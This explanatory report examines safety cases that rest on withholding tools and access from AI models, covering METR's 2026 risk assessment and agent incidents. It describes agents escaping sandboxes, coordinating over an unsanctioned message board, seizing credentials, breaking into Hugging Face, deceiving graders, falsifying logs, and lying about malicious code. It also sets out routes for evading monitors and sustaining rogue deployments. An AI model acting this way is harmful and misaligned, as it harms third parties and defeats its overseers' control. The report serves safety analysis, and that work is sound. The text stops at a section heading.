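# Signs that withheld tools and access no longer limit AI models

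## What an inability argument claims, and what is withheld

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces text. To act on the world, it also needs tools and access, such as a program that runs the code it writes, an internet connection, or an account with permission to change a file. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world. Developers choose which affordances a model gets, and they often cite the ones they have withheld as a reason to think the model could not cause a catastrophe.

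That reason is a form of inability argument, which claims that the system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Under this definition, a developer who argues from inability need not assume anything about what the model wants, or whether it wants anything. The argument depends on ability and access, both of which people can measure. Both also change as models improve, so a claim of inability that was sound for one model may be false for its successor.

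### Safety cases

An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to aerospace, cars and healthcare, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch for an AI model, the objective is a yearly chance below one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Changes in access can take a model outside the scope, so a case written for a model without internet access no longer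 applies once someone connects it.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort safety arguments into four kinds and explain them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In the inability argument, the robber is an infant. In the control argument, the robber is in jail. In the trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but doesn't, and in the deference argument, a credible head of security vouches that the diamond is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four arguments in that order as models grow more powerful.

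A strict inability argument must hold in every setting. The developer must show that the model would fail to cause the harm even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or after anyone could download its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Clymer and colleagues break this into steps. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways the model or its users could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out anything on the list. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks and checks that it still fails. The argument also depends on claims that are harder to support: that this training brings out what the model can do, that the model will not pick up the missing skill while in use, and that the red team searched about as well as a real adversary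 would. Since no red team thinks of everything, Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, the gap between the hardest version of a task that the model can manage and the version that would be dangerous.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked the method out for cyberattacks. Their chain runs as follows:

1. The objective is that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk. From it the developer derives risk models, each with an attacker, a means and a target. One example is a technical non-expert whom the model helps to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The template concentrates on the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with those will hardly help with harder ones.
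2. Each risk model becomes a set of proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must recover a string hidden in a target system. The tasks come with a threshold. For the non-expert, it is the performance of the next tier up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. The developer chooses evaluation settings, such as the model working alone, the model with a person overseeing it, or people attempting the tasks with its help.
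4. The result is a score below the threshold in every setting, with evidence that the evaluators tested the model properly.

Goemans and colleagues list defeaters, which are reasons why links in this chain might break. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. Attackers may have better training data than the evaluators had. The score may be too low, either because the evaluators did not draw out the model's full ability or because the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

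Anyone who cites a capability test as proof of safety is making an inability argument, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. The template only makes explicit what was already common practice. Confidence in such an argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that inability and control arguments both require ability to stay below some level, so both should fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

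The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan object more fundamentally that AI developers test a finished model and infer safety from the absence of bad results. An aircraft engine, they argue, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. This objection applies most strongly to arguments that rest only on test scores. It applies less to withholding internet access, which is a design decision, although a developer can reverse it by changing settings.

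### The argument from withheld access

An argument from withheld affordances sits somewhere between the infant and the jail. The developer concedes that the model might do harm with the right connections and relies on their absence. Clymer and colleagues would file the purest case, isolation, under control: the model can influence the world only through a few intended channels, and it cannot do the harm through those. The argument has three premises:

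1. The harm requires affordance A.
2. The developer withholds A in this setting.
3. The model cannot obtain A, replace it or do without it before someone notices.

Sharkey and colleagues supply a vocabulary that makes the difference from strict inability exact. A system's *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances whatever. Its *contextual* capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could make available to itself. Their example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but, given a browser, could find a calculator. In set notation:

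contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A strict inability argument places the harm outside the absolute set. Premises 1 and 2 place it only outside the contextual set, which is a much weaker result, so premise 3 has to cover most of the gap between the contextual and reachable sets. It doesn't have to cover the whole gap because Sharkey and colleagues count as reachable anything that a system could *eventually* make available, while premise 3 has a time limit. A route too slow to escape notice therefore does not undermine the argument.

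Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent is a model that works through a job step by step using software tools, and the sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside. The harm is that the agent copies its own weights to an outside server and keeps running there. Premise 1 seems true, since the copy has to leave through some connection. An engineer can check premise 2 by inspecting the sandbox.

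Premise 3 takes longer to check, because the agent might get around the lack of a connection in three ways. It might *obtain* one through a fault in the sandbox or from a person who grants it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, advise planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances. The agent might *replace* the connection by acting through people and programs that receive its work and have a connection themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a model with read-only access to a database. The model can't change the records directly, but it may still have other routes to harm if its outputs influence people or feed into systems with broader permissions. Or the agent might *do without* a connection and start an extra copy of itself on the company's own machines. The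 company would then have a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, even though no data had left the building.

An inability argument can also stop holding over time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in that period but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. If METR is right, the claim that models cannot cause this kind of harm was already doubtful by early 2026, and the argument rested largely on the developers' ability to find and stop rogue deployments.

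The example also shows that measurement helps mainly with premise 3. Premise 1 rests on analysis, which can be wrong, but no test score will settle it. Premise 2 can be checked by inspection. An increase in the next model's capability can by itself make premise 3 false, but not the other two, and nearly everything evaluators can track over time bears on premise 3.

### What developers withhold

Lists of affordances vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about the models that AI companies use internally, gives code execution, internet access and persistent memory as examples of what a developer might limit. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists nine kinds of resources that an agent may affect through its tools, including credentials, cloud infrastructure, memory stores and physical machinery. The six below matter most for arguments about catastrophe. An "instance" is one running copy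 of a model.

| Withheld affordance | What it would let a model do | What its absence should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Reach outside servers, services and people | Copying itself out; attacks on outside systems |
| Memory between sessions | Carry plans and findings forward | Schemes too long for a single session |
| Contact with other instances | Divide up work, agree on a course of action | Joint action by many copies; collusion between an agent and the model that monitors it |
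| Credentials | Log in and act with someone's authority | Tampering with systems; access to stored weights |
| Money | Rent servers, buy services, pay people | Survival without the developer's support |
| Computing power | Run further copies, train other models | Replication and growth |

The rows depend on one another. Money buys computing power, internet access offers ways to earn money, and one credential may lead to both. Clymer and colleagues' list of catastrophe strategies includes one that links several rows, in which AI systems survive and replicate on the internet at a profit until they have built up significant funds. A developer who withholds five of the six may therefore have withheld less than it seems.

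What a model can access also depends on where it is used. A model that has no control over computing power as a public chatbot may work directly with data centres and internal tools inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* pointed out in April 2025 that no outside body oversaw such access. Premise 2 is false for a model in that position, and the developer needs a different argument.

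A developer can withhold an affordance *in fact*, by leaving it out (the machine has no network connection), or *by policy*, by forbidding its use (the connection works, but the model has instructions to leave it alone). Stix and colleagues draw a similar line between affordances and permissions, the authorisations a system has to use what is available. They say a developer should ask whether the task needs the affordance at all before limiting it through permissions. Where only a policy stands in the way, the model can use the affordance simply by breaking a rule, so the developer is relying on the model's trustworthiness. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of withholding is in place, and developers can be mistaken about it too. For example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI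 agents had coordinated in July 2026 over a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned.

Actually withholding tools and access is safer, but it makes the systems less useful. Clymer and colleagues observe that isolated systems could not automate even half of cognitive work, because most of that work involves interacting with the world.

### Indicators and tripwires

An indicator is a measured quantity whose rise weakens an inability argument. A tripwire is an indicator value, set in advance, that requires a specified action when a model reaches it. When a town monitors a river for flooding, for example, the river's height is the indicator and the height at which the town must evacuate is the tripwire.

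*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes tripwires as capabilities rather than numbers and ties them to if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have mitigations Y in place, delaying development or deployment if necessary. In an early example from 2023, Anthropic committed to specific measures to secure its models' weights if the models became able to survive and replicate on the internet. In Clymer and colleagues' reconstruction of the reasoning, AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions on its servers well enough. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer can no longer rely on inability and must rely on security and monitoring instead.

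Karnofsky also asks that a tripwire point towards a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. A model that fails an easy test is far from dangerous, but once a model passes, the test no longer gives evidence that it is safe or clear evidence that it is dangerous. A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, and Karnofsky would have developers act on the strong possibility that the model has it.

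The margin of safety is a leading indicator that premise 3 will fail, because it shrinks while the dangerous task is still out of the model's reach. A count of actual breakouts is a lagging indicator, since it rises only after the premise has failed. Lagging indicators are easier to believe because they record events, but they make poor tripwires. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch novel kinds of cyberattack, and they list as a defeater the possibility that harm could occur before the monitors can detect it and respond.

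Five indicators are candidates for tracking premise 3. Task length is the time a human expert would need for the longest jobs a model can complete. It concerns memory between sessions, because a model that can finish a week's work in one stretch has less need to carry anything over. Replication tests concern internet access, credentials, money and computing power. Evaluators use them to check, one step at a time and in closed environments, whether a model could acquire these things and set up a copy of itself. Unsupervised operation is how long agents keep going without a person stepping in. It concerns both memory and the human help that a developer might expect a model to need. It also affects how long a problem can go unnoticed, because agents that seldom need a person give people fewer occasions to notice one.

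Hidden communication concerns contact with other instances, and to some extent memory, since a model could leave a message for a later session of itself. The usual worry is steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or data. Undetected underperformance corresponds to no affordance in the table. It affects how far anyone can trust results on the other four, because a low score is poor evidence of inability if the model could be underperforming undetected.

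## The case that withheld affordances still bind

A developer can accept that AI models are already excellent programmers and still think that withheld tools and access prevent catastrophe. On the best version of this view, a seriously harmful plan takes skills besides programming that models lack, and a model needs more of those skills for every affordance it has to acquire for itself.

### The weakest step

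A coding agent that tries to copy its own weights out of a company's sandbox needs an internet connection and an account on an outside server. If it starts with both, it only has to move a large file before anyone stops it. If it starts with neither, it must find a connection, get an account, find money for the server, and then move the file. Every step must succeed, so an agent that is superb at three of the four and hopeless at the other will fail, and a test that averaged its skill over all four would overstate the danger.

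Each extra step also gives people another chance to notice, because it leaves traces such as an odd login or a charge that nobody ordered. Failed attempts leave traces too, which puts agents at a particular disadvantage. They do best when they can make many small attempts, get quick feedback and build on whatever worked, a process researchers call hill-climbing. An agent trying to stay hidden may get only one attempt, because a failure can give it away. METR found agents "much weaker in domains that made hill-climbing difficult or risky", as quoted in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026). If that is right, withholding an affordance both lengthens the plan and adds steps of the kind that agents are worst at.

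Thinking of a plan as a chain of steps can make a developer overconfident, however. A plan often has several possible routes, so blocking one step matters little if the agent can go around it. A company that runs thousands of agents also gives a rare success many chances to occur. The chain may also be short. Agents inside AI companies usually work with the permissions of the employee who started them, according to 80,000 Hours, and those permissions often include tools for starting jobs on the company's cloud machines. An agent with those tools already has some computing power and doesn't need to obtain it.

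### What METR tested

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, provides the most direct evidence on which step in the chain fails. It grew out of METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), which planned regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Each assessment would examine a company rather than a single model, which suits the question because what an agent can get away with depends on the company's permissions and monitoring as well as the agent's skill.

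The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one for the industry. The companies could withhold their own non-public information from the public report.

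METR examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment and how much resistance such a deployment could withstand. It organised its evidence under means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

To assess means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists the companies' accounts of how they used agents, public information about real-world performance, and "noteworthy absences of evidence".

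The results were very uneven. Agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as it is when rewriting a program, looking for security flaws or making code run faster. In MirrorCode, one of the benchmarks, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could do this for programs that would take people weeks.

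Agents did much worse at strategic judgement, at stealth and at predicting what an adversary would notice and do. In one test, a METR researcher collected 32 strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective and half not. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The test was too small to rule out modest skill, but it would have revealed strong skill. It was also easier than the real task, since a rogue agent would have to come up with a good strategy by itself. When agents did try to act covertly, they made obvious mistakes. Some gave incoherent justifications, and some checked on their own sabotage in ways that drew a monitor's attention.

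Poor judgement also showed up in work that needed no stealth. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs, even though it had internet access and money, two of the affordances that developers most often withhold.

Drawing on dozens of incidents, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, though, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours thinks the main reason for an agent to start a rogue deployment in mid-2026 would be to get more computing power for its current task. If agents have had no reason to keep a rogue deployment going, the absence of long-lasting ones is weak evidence that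 they couldn't sustain one.

To study opportunity, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue agent. He defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but he could plan in private, which an AI agent could not. METR concluded that monitors with access to his notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. According to METR, none of the companies' most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down in their chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

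Rein also found that the ordinary way of setting up long cloud jobs could leave a rogue agent with enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. The agent would then need to take many actions to accomplish anything meaningful. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most, and could then undo most of its actions.

### Starting and sustaining a rogue deployment

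METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Robustness here depends on how hard people are trying to find or stop the deployment. METR based its conclusion on the levels below.

| What the deployment would have to withstand | METR's judgement for February and March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the person using the agent | Plausibly within reach for a small deployment |
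| An active investigation by the company | Out of reach for a deployment of significant scale |
| A high-priority effort by the company to shut it down | Out of reach for a deployment of significant scale |

The second level requires the deployment to stay hidden during an investigation, while the third requires it to survive a shutdown effort after the company knows about it, for example because some copies remain when staff delete the others.

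To start running agents in secret, an agent only needs to take roughly the computing power its user could access, set up machines to run agents on it, and keep the user from noticing. To last for weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, it would also have to understand what was monitoring it, keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, keep its credentials valid, create backup copies and stay in touch with them. Its activity would meanwhile show up in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and all of those records would have to be consistent if an investigation began.

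An intruder in a computer system normally needs to find only one gap, while the defender has to close them all. This imbalance reverses once the intruder is inside and wants to stay, because it then has to keep every record consistent, and the defender needs to find only one discrepancy.

That advantage exists only if somebody is looking. For its upper two levels, METR assumes that the company already suspects something, and companies have differed widely in how long they take to become suspicious. OpenAI has been both fast and slow. In one case that Rein has cited, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended after another two and a half hours. In the episode that ended with the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and gone unnoticed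 for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI has said that those were research systems running with reduced safeguards. Two months is still far longer than the few days or weeks that Rein had estimated for Anthropic, and it gives even a clumsy agent enough time to try many routes around a restriction.

METR didn't expect its verdict to last, and predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months". In another passage, which Futurism (2026) quotes, METR said this increase was likely unless alignment, security and monitoring improved. The forecast therefore depended on whether defences kept up with agents, and Anthropic was already fixing the weaknesses that Rein found.

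METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second *Frontier Risk Report* had appeared by early December, so the forecast is unconfirmed and the verdict is nine months old. METR's later work covers related questions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at one company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Neither paper assesses how well a rogue deployment would now withstand an investigation.

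### Which reasons would outlast stronger models

Models' weakness at stealth and strategy is the part of the case most likely to disappear. AI companies are working hard to teach models to make a long plan, notice when it is failing and change it, because that skill would help a paying customer as much as a rogue agent. 80,000 Hours expects the companies to succeed eventually but doesn't know whether larger versions of today's training will be enough or whether they will need new methods.

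There were signs of change even before METR's assessment began. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Anthropic's results on SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmful side task. Earlier Claude models tended to spoil the attempt by mentioning the side task in their reasoning. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was much better at avoiding this, although it did worse than its predecessors in the test's other two conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that later in the year, the UK AI Security Institute saw models deceive real people during safety tests. One of them, Claude Mythos, lied to people by calling malicious code it had written an innocent mistake. The agents were being tested on offensive hacking, which called for some aggression. But a model that can invent a cover story for a particular person has at least some grasp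 of what an adversary will believe.

However, Rein (2026) judged in October, in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, that AI systems were still relatively bad at concealing what they did, since recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. This is useful evidence about known incidents but limited evidence about concealment in general, because a well-hidden incident would not be among them.

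It is hard to estimate how fast this weakness might disappear. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). The philosopher Toby Ord estimated about 1.4 times from the published test scores. Both estimates come from tasks that are easy to grade, such as coding problems with a right answer, and nobody knows whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. Stealth and strategy are among the messier skills, so agents may still be as poor at them as METR found, or they may have improved a good deal in ways these scores don't measure.

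The argument that withholding an affordance adds steps is somewhat stronger. A more capable model without an internet connection still has to find one, and the developer still has a chance to notice. But extra steps protect because agents fail at some of them. They do little to hinder an agent that hardly ever fails, and an agent that understands the monitoring may leave fewer traces. Withholding an affordance would then slow the agent down without stopping it.

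Whether a model's reasoning is readable depends on how developers build and train it. Even a much more capable model would expose its plans to a monitor if it still had to write out its long reasoning. A developer could end that protection by adopting a design that let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, or by training the reasoning to look harmless. The four companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Developers make these choices again with each new model, so someone has to check the protection each time.

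Some barriers don't rely on a model's weaknesses. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights. An agent with one employee's permissions therefore couldn't reach the weights alone, however well it could code. It would have to persuade or deceive a second person, so the barrier still helps, but less against a model that is good at deception. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

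Records that an agent cannot alter would also remain useful. A rogue deployment uses computing power, which even a more capable agent needs to run. The agent might be able to change the records of that use, so Rein wants companies to treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical to security. Someone also has to read the records, as the two months at OpenAI showed.

The power to switch agents off depends least on how clever they are, as long as they run on machines that the company controls. The company cannot switch off a copy that reaches somebody else's machines, so withholding internet access would remain worthwhile even if it only delayed such an escape. A company may also have less control over its own machines than it believes. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which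 an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and lost access to its systems. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together.

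## The case that capable models obtain what they are denied

Much of a coding agent's ordinary work is getting around things that are missing. A file isn't where the instructions say it is, or a program won't install, and the more useful agent finds another way. An agent may treat a missing internet connection as another such obstacle. If it does, improving this skill, which customers pay for, also weakens the third premise of the argument from withheld access, that a model cannot obtain, replace or do without what it lacks before someone notices.

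Training can make models more inclined to obtain what they are denied, as well as more able to. 80,000 Hours says that developers reward models for attacking problems with whatever means they find, or at least for convincing a grader that they have solved them. OpenAI published some evidence of this in August 2026, in a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In a training run that helped produce the main model involved, the model probed systems outside its tasks more often as training went on. In another training case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the site's interface didn't allow. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and earned a reward.

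### What OpenAI's agents regained

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, one for each training or test run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. But they had an internal service for installing software packages, which many agents shared, and they used it to contact one another and reach the internet.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file that was unavailable, so it left a note on the service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. They didn't need to hack anything to do this, because the login OpenAI had given them already allowed it. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the service. An internal team saw signs of both activities at about that time.

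On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The responders also saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic through the service that it failed. Investigators then found that the agents had obtained administrator rights. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew of, withdrew the shared login and brought up an empty replacement on 6 July. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know of the message board or see why contact between agents mattered.

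The repair held for about 47 hours. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC) agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Later that day they had a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old one, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI thinks the agents probably got the idea from this training.

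Wijk and colleagues reconstructed what followed from the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, limited to dates that OpenAI set. The transcripts were so long that the three researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them, which makes the finer counts approximate. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

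The agents that looked for help mostly had tasks that no model has solved. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test have never been solved by a model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join in. Within hours, the group had worked out the secret strings that count as proof of success. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the strings, so they looked for a way to deceive the grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of other agents.

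The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the grader. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a single machine to administrative access across several clusters. They also copied private data and four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, and many recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

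OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI realised that its agents were involved only on 20 July, after an alert the day before led staff to agents running on another unreleased model. Those agents had found key material left over from the earlier activity, used it to regain administrator rights and moved further into OpenAI's own systems.

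The table gives the time between the return of each affordance and the first sign that OpenAI staff had noticed.

| Withheld affordance | Regained before the repair of 6 July? | Regained after it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Yes, by 26 May; an internal team noticed at about the same time | Yes, on 8 July; unnoticed for 11 to 12 days |
| Contact between agents | Yes, from 13 May; unnoticed for about two weeks | Yes, on 8 July; unnoticed for 11 to 12 days |
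| Memory across runs | Yes, through notes on the message board; noticed no earlier than the board itself | Yes, by 9 July; unnoticed for 10 to 11 days |
| Credentials | Yes, administrator rights on 26 June; unnoticed for 9 days | Yes, Hugging Face logins on 10 July (unnoticed for about 10 days) and administrator rights on 13 July (6 to 7 days) |

Press accounts that the agents went unnoticed for two months are therefore only partly right. Staff saw parts of the activity around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but nobody connected them until 20 July. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Premise 3 should count the time until someone acts. If it counts only the time until someone notices, it is too generous to developers, because agents kept their internet access for weeks after an internal team had seen them using it.

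### Many agents and the weakest step

The argument that a long plan fails at its weakest step assumes that one agent has to manage every step. Let *p* be an agent's chance of managing any single step. Alone, it completes a plan of *s* steps with probability *p*^*s*. If *N* agents each try every step and share whatever works, the group fails at a step only when all *N* of them fail, so its chance of completing the plan is

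(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)^*s*

An agent with a 1% chance of completing each step of a four-step plan completes the whole plan once in 100 million attempts on average. If 700 such agents attempt each step and one success lets them all move on, the group completes the plan 99.6% of the time.

Real agents will do worse than this calculation suggests. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so their failures are not independent, and more attempts don't help with a step that no copy can complete. A single failed attempt can also expose the whole group. But the calculation depends on agents being able to share results and keep trying after a failure, and the agents in July could do both. On 6 July, agents made at least three unsuccessful attempts to get back online, and others could still try.

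Wijk and colleagues judged that sharing also let the group reach milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some experiments required an agent to end its run or risk failing its own task, so only the other agents could use the result. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for these experiments, sometimes under pressure from the others.

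METR found earlier in the year that agents were poor at strategy, and the events in July support this. The agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist, and many attacked Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help. They got out of the sandbox despite their poor judgement. Agents with better judgement might have handed in the strings and stopped. Poor strategy may still limit what agents can do with the access they gain, or how long they can keep it, but this case gives little reason to expect it to stop them from gaining access.

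### Incidents at other developers

The July attack was unusual in scale, but agents had been exceeding their limits in smaller ways for some time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for its assessment of February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

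No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in any of the 44 cases, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The list includes only known incidents, so it is weak evidence about hidden ones. It also can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's published accounts of its models, and that number may reflect how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave.

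The July agents came closer to corrupting the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain falsified records of what an agent did. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and no agent they found had managed to rewrite earlier entries. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors rely on some other record.

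OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

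The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was not and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It is encouraging that the newer model stopped, but three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

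These incidents are weak evidence about whether a model can obtain a connection, because the models already had one. They do count against premise 2, since Anthropic's staff believed for around three months that they had withheld that connection. The Mythos 5 run does contain one example of a model doing without an affordance. The model needed a phone number to open an account, tried several ways to get money for one, and failed at all of them. It then found a free route that needed no phone number, so the lack of money delayed it but didn't stop it.

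Reports from elsewhere are weaker evidence. Meta also said that its AI systems had gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions online. In the Anthropic case, the institute had deliberately provided internet access, so the agent did not have to obtain it. An earlier test at Anthropic is better evidence of ability. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview escaped a restricted environment and reached the internet, and that the researcher in charge learned of it from an unexpected email. The model had been instructed to try to escape, so the test does not show whether it would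 do so unasked.

### How far the defenders' replies succeed

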